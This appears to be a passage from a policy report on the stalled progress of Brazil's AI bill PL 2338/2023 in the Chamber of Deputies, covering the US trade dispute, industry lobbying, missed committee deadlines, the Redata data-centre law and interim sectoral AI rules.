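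On 1 June 2026 USTR (2026) concluded that Brazilian practices in all six areas justified action. Its digital findings covered the secret court orders, the penalties for companies that disobeyed them, and the favourable treatment of Brazil's own payment system. USTR made no finding for the time being on two of its original digital complaints, the Supreme Court's liability decision and data transfers, according to CM Trade Law's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). It did not add AI regulation to its complaints.

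### How American companies raised the AI bill

The pressure on PL 2338/2023 came from trade associations. When the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) invited comments on any Brazilian practice that put American digital companies at a disadvantage, several associations objected to the bill, which was still in committee.

The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025) included the AI bill in a list of "several harmful digital policy measures" that it said would target or disproportionately affect American companies. The list also contained digital competition rules, network fees, data centre regulations and digital services taxes. Global Voices' *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s* (2025) describes similar complaints by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, and names PL 2338/2023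 among their targets. USTR's complaints overlap considerably with the industry's, but USTR did not adopt the complaint about the AI bill in its findings.

NetChoice, another association to which Google and Meta belong, made the most specific objection. It condemned "protectionist AI regulations with licensing fees", presumably meaning the payments for copyright works. The charge of protectionism has some basis, because under the Senate's text rights holders who live abroad can receive payment only if their country assures Brazilians the same treatment. An American developer might therefore have to pay Brazilian musicians while American musicians received nothing. But Brazilian developers would owe the same payments. Extending the right to all foreign creators would answer the charge, but it would also increase developers' costs, which NetChoice is unlikely to want.

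American copyright owners had different priorities. IIPA (2026), an alliance of film, music, publishing and software associations, asked Brazil to make its AI proposals meet the intellectual property standards of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort to agree principles for advanced AI. It also asked Brazil to drop plans for "an additional remuneration right" for copyright holders. That request was not specifically about AI, but it suggests that large rights holders may prefer negotiating their own licences to receiving a statutory payment like the one the bill would create.

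The AI bill appears to have been outside the scope of USTR's Section 301 investigation. The best evidence is a letter of 1 July 2026 from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brazil Section 301 USTR Approved* (2026), which listed proposed legislation on artificial intelligence among "measures beyond the scope of this investigation" and encouraged USTR to raise it in its talks with Brazil. The business group supported many of USTR's findings and wanted action on the AI bill, so it had good reason to claim that the investigation already covered it.

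The same group wanted Brazil to change its rules through negotiation and opposed broad tariffs, which it thought would hurt American manufacturers and make a settlement harder. On 15 July USTR (2026) nevertheless imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. Greer cited as reasons the punishment of technology companies that refused to censor political speech, weaker action against corruption, and the use of illegally logged land. He said he remained open to negotiations. American officials could still raise the AI bill in any talks, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked.

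### Whether the dispute slowed the bill

The tariffs may have slowed the bill, but this is only an inference. The timing gives it some support, since USTR opened its investigation four months before Ribeiro missed his deadline of 25 November 2025. Deputies might well have hesitated to pass another law that American companies disliked while exporters were facing tariffs.

Other events fit less well with the idea that the threat of tariffs deterred the Brazilian government from regulating technology. The committee held nine of its twelve hearings after the investigation had begun. In September 2025, while the investigation was still under way, Lula's government sent Congress the digital markets bill, which challenged the American companies much more directly than the AI bill did.

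Eight days after USTR announced its findings in June 2026, Motta also blamed the delay on the unfinished text and the need to talk to the Senate first. He may have had reasons he did not state, but both of these obstacles were real and would have existed without the tariffs.

American pressure may even have made concessions harder. The Rio Times reported that when USTR criticised Pix, which about 175 million people use, Lula replied that nobody would make Brazil change it. The AI bill has no comparable public following, so the government could change it with less political damage. But deputies who wanted to relax its rules during the dispute risked appearing to act for Washington.

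## The rapporteur's opinion: disputed amendments and missed dates

Ribeiro had apparently still not filed his opinion in early December 2026, more than a year after the date in the committee's work plan. The last definite confirmation dates from 21 August, when *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, described the bill as awaiting the opinion, with no date set for a vote. No opinion or leaked draft has surfaced since.

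There are therefore no written amendments to compare with the Senate's text, only remarks that Ribeiro and Motta made to journalists and at conferences. Ribeiro has already reversed one of the most specific remarks.

### What Ribeiro has said about the disputed points

In December 2025 Ribeiro told an audience that his text would absorb two other proposals: a government bill on the SIA (the planned network of AI regulators) and Redata, the tax regime for data centres, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025). The Senate's text does not contain Redata. Ribeiro also said he would finish his text within days.

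His reported remarks on copyright, high-risk systems and liability are much vaguer. At a forum in Lisbon in June 2026, he argued for a "living law", presumably one that regulators can adapt as the technology changes (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026).

For high-risk systems, the idea of a "living law" is compatible with both the Senate's rule, which lists the uses and lets regulators add to them, and a much shorter list that would leave most of the decisions to regulators. Companies complain that the category is too broad, while campaigners think the Senate had already taken too much out of it. A living law could disappoint either side, depending on who updates it, so the choice of regulator would matter even more than it does now.

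The Senate's version of the bill would make developers pay for the copyrighted works they use in training, and Ribeiro has published no alternative. At the Social Communication Council's debate in August 2026, specialists and government representatives said the law should protect journalism and copyright without preventing innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Nearly everyone in the dispute could agree to that, but it doesn't settle when developers should have to pay, which witnesses had disputed at the hearings. Ribeiro would face objections from creators if he removed the payment requirement and from technology associations if he kept it.

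The Senate mostly left liability to the existing civil and consumer codes. The closest the Chamber's leadership has come to stating a position is Motta's remark in June that freedom could be combined with "a type of accountability", which is compatible with almost any liability rule. Start-ups want the law to divide liability between developers, suppliers and users. Consumer groups would have good reason to resist this, because a victim might then have to work out which company was at fault before claiming compensation.

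Both sides are still arguing about the Senate's version. The industry federation of Minas Gerais (FIEMG, 2025) based its study of the bill's effect on companies on the text of 10 December 2024 and warned that that text could change before final approval.

### The government's companion bill

On 8 December 2025, about two weeks after Ribeiro's opinion was due, Lula's government sent Congress its own bill, which would establish the SIA and formally designate the ANPD as its coordinator. The Senate's text already does both.

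The most likely explanation is constitutional. Article 61 of the Constitution reserves to the president the right to propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, and the Supreme Court has extended this rule to laws that give such bodies new duties. PL 2338/2023 was proposed by a senator, yet it gives a large role to the ANPD, an executive agency. A company facing a fine could argue that Congress had no power to initiate that part of the law. Under Supreme Court precedent, Lula could not cure such a defect by signing the bill, but a bill proposed by the president would avoid it.

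The Chamber can join the government's bill to PL 2338/2023, since its rules allow related bills to move together. A Senate bill takes precedence over one that started in the Chamber, so PL 2338/2023 would lead and Ribeiro could write a single substitute text covering both. This is presumably what he meant by absorbing the government's bill.

Joining the two bills, however, limits how far deputies could expand the ANPD, which some witnesses at the hearings wanted, because the Constitution forbids Congress to add spending to bills that only the president may propose. A court would also have to accept that the proposal still counts as the president's once it has become part of a senator's bill. That argument is easier to make if Ribeiro stays close to the government's wording.

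The merger would also limit the Senate's options. If the government's bill passed the Chamber separately, senators would receive it as a new bill and could rewrite it. If its provisions were part of PL 2338/2023, senators could only accept or reject them, and rejecting them would bring back the Senate's own rules on the SIA, along with the constitutional problem.

TozziniFreire thought the companion bill had complicated the legislative position. It probably did in the short term, because Ribeiro had to fit a second text into an opinion that was already late. But the companion bill also addresses a weakness that might otherwise have emerged in court after the law took effect.

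### How Redata joined the package and left it

Redata gives companies tax benefits on equipment for data centres in return for certain commitments. The government created it in 2025 as a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress turns it into law within a fixed period. That period was running out when Ribeiro said in December that he would put Redata in the AI bill.

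The measure lapsed. The Chamber passed the incentives early in 2026 as a separate bill, PL 278/2026, and sent it to the Senate. Ribeiro said on 17 June that he did not intend to include them in PL 2338/2023, because the Chamber had already voted on them, Sobreira reported. He had asked Pacheco, who wrote the AI bill, to be Redata's "godfather" in the Senate, and was also appealing to Senate president Davi Alcolumbre for a vote.

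His change of mind was reasonable. In December, adding Redata to the AI bill might have saved the tax regime, which was about to expire. By June, it would have meant voting twice on the same incentives and tying them to an unresolved dispute over copyright and liability.

Redata then moved quickly. In late August, Lula, Alcolumbre and Motta announced that it would be a priority for September (Cruz and Dias, *O Redata avançou e a sociedade ficou de fora*, 2026). The Senate passed it on 1 September. The Senate rapporteur, Cid Gomes, accepted only changes of wording. Any change of substance would have sent the bill back to the Chamber for another vote (Queiroz, *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito*, 2026). Lula signed it on 15 September (Peduzzi, *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters*, 2026), and it became Law 15.504 of 2026. The law includes penalties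 for companies that break its conditions (Senado Notícias, *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada*, 2026).

Cruz and Dias, who write a newsletter critical of the technology industry, had urged Lula not to sign. They argued that Congress had left the public out and failed to protect people and the environment, and that data centres do not necessarily help a country develop its own technology. They also noted that both Lula and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro had promised to attract data centres, which helps explain why a tax break could pass during an election campaign.

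The separation may have made the AI bill harder to pass. A combined bill would have paired the rules companies disliked with incentives that both companies and the government wanted. Now that Redata is law, supporters of regulation can no longer offer those incentives in exchange for votes.

### The missed dates

The committee's work plan set the first date, and Ribeiro and Motta announced the others.

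| Date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Ribeiro's opinion | He did not finish it |
| Before the recess of December 2025 | Committee vote | The committee ended the year without voting |
| 19 May 2026 | Ribeiro's final opinion | Postponed |
| 27 May 2026 | Plenary vote | Postponed |
| 9 June 2026 | Committee vote | Motta ruled out a vote that week |
| End of June 2026 | Plenary vote | Postponed until after the October elections |

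In December 2025, specialists told Correio Braziliense that there had not been enough time to write a detailed text that balanced innovation, political freedom and fair elections. The government's companion bill had arrived only two weeks before the recess, so lack of time was a plausible reason for that delay.

It does not explain why the next two dates, which Motta and Ribeiro agreed on in May 2026, were missed. TozziniFreire blamed political deadlock, the election calendar and a lack of consensus on sensitive provisions, but did not name the provisions.

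The June dates lasted an even shorter time. On 8 June, PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that Motta would push for a committee vote by the following day and a plenary vote by the end of the month. The next day, he told reporters that there would be no vote that week. Ribeiro was still drafting his report, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins reported that Motta also mentioned a blocked agenda and the need to talk to the Senate.

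A chamber's agenda is blocked when it is late in voting on a provisional measure or on a bill for which the president has requested urgency. The Constitution then requires the chamber to deal with that measure or bill before most other business. This can delay other votes for days or weeks, but it did not stop Ribeiro from publishing his opinion.

By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The elections made a difficult vote harder, but the lack of an agreed text better explains the delay. Campaigns keep deputies away from Brasília, and few would want a fight with either artists or technology companies just before asking for votes. Yet the Senate passed Redata, on which congressional leaders and the president agreed, on 1 September, about a month before the first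 round.

### What happens when the legislature ends

Congress's ordinary session closes on 22 December, so in early December 2026 the committee had less than three weeks to receive an opinion, give members time to study it, and vote on it, unless Congress called an extraordinary session during the recess.

Ribeiro's post as rapporteur ends when the committee lapses on 31 January 2027. PL 2338/2023 and the government's companion bill will both survive, because the Chamber's rules protect Senate bills and proposals from another branch of government.

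How much work carries over depends on how far the committee has got. If it approves an opinion before the deadline, the new plenary can take the bill up from there. If Ribeiro files an opinion but the committee does not vote on it, his successor could copy or discard it. A new rapporteur would not need to repeat the 2025 hearings, because their transcripts and summaries would remain available.

The new Chamber will elect its president in February, who could set up another special committee, with new members and a new chair, or send the bill to the permanent committees. Ribeiro could become rapporteur again if he has a seat in the new Chamber.

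Deputies could also bypass the committee with an urgency motion, before or after the change of legislature. Under Article 155 of the Chamber's rules, party leaders who represent a majority of deputies can ask for an immediate vote on a matter of pressing national interest. At least 257 deputies must approve the request. Ribeiro could still be the rapporteur in the plenary.

This would skip the committee stage, but somebody would still have to write the text, and the lack of a text has stopped the bill so far. It would also give deputies and the public very little time to read the text. Campaigners had asked for the opposite in their open letter of December 2025.

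Lula can separately request urgency, but only for bills he has proposed himself. He could do this for the companion bill. Each house would then have 45 days to vote before the bill began to block other business. If Congress passed only that bill, Brazil would have a system of AI regulators before it had the general rules they were supposed to enforce.

### Narrower bills and interim rules

Other committees of the Chamber have acted without waiting for the rapporteur's opinion. In June 2026 the Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation approved a bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill requires transparency, human review of automated decisions, the deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination. The right to human review overlaps with the Senate's text, and the audits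 resemble what campaigners have asked Ribeiro to add.

In August the same committee approved a version of PL 6706/25, by the deputy Amom Mandel. The bill would amend the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, so that its rules on protecting and processing data also cover data used by AI systems, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reported.

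Committee approval is an early step. Neither bill would replace a general law, but either could conflict with one. Marcelo Senise, who heads an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, told Correio Braziliense in December 2025 that deputies had introduced more than 230 bills on AI. He wanted the same committee to consider them all because he feared that Congress would otherwise produce a "patchwork quilt". The Chamber can attach related bills to PL 2338/2023 to prevent this, but attached bills then have to wait for Ribeiro too, so a deputy with a narrow and popular proposal has little reason to want it attached.

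Brazil's elections already have rules on AI. The Superior Electoral Court, which runs them, amended its campaign rules in 2024 to ban deepfakes and require clear notices when campaigns use AI. It planned to approve its rules for the 2026 elections by March 2026. Startupi described the court's demands on companies for 2026 as immediate and severe.

Even a vote in December 2025 would have come too late to change the electoral process for 2026. The Constitution requires such changes to be in place a year before polling day, and that deadline had passed on 4 October 2025, as the lawyer Alexandre Basílio pointed out to Correio Braziliense. Voters therefore lost less protection from the delay than some of the specialists quoted in the same article suggested. But Izabelle Lima, of the São Paulo bar association's electoral law committee, said the electoral court could not create a general AI law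 by resolution.

Several sector regulators have also acted, according to TozziniFreire. In February 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and bars AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. It was due to take effect on 26 August. The telecoms regulator, Anatel, requires operators to follow eight principles when they use AI, including non-discrimination and transparency. The securities commission, CVM, has so far created a division whose tasks include writing guidelines.

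These measures follow the sectoral approach that many witnesses preferred at the hearings, and they are specific enough for hospitals and telecoms companies to use. They do much less for people rejected by recruitment software or arrested after a false facial recognition match. The Senate's text was meant to cover such cases with a single set of rights.

The ANPD is running a regulatory sandbox with three companies. Metatext works on the security of autonomous AI agents, Synapse AI on managing railways in real time, and Prevvine on a medical system built on customised language models. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, and the ANPD published its first monitoring report on 2 July.

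The report found that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which is involved in the programme. It also described the companies' safeguards. Metatext uses synthetic data to reduce risks, Synapse AI replaces identifying details with pseudonyms, and Prevvine has medical professionals help assess its system. Later cycles were to cover security, transparency and data governance, and the programme was due to end in December 2026. The three companies volunteered, so the programme cannot show how the ANPD would handle a company that resisted an order, but it gives ANPD staff some practice with AI systems before Congress decides what powers to give them.
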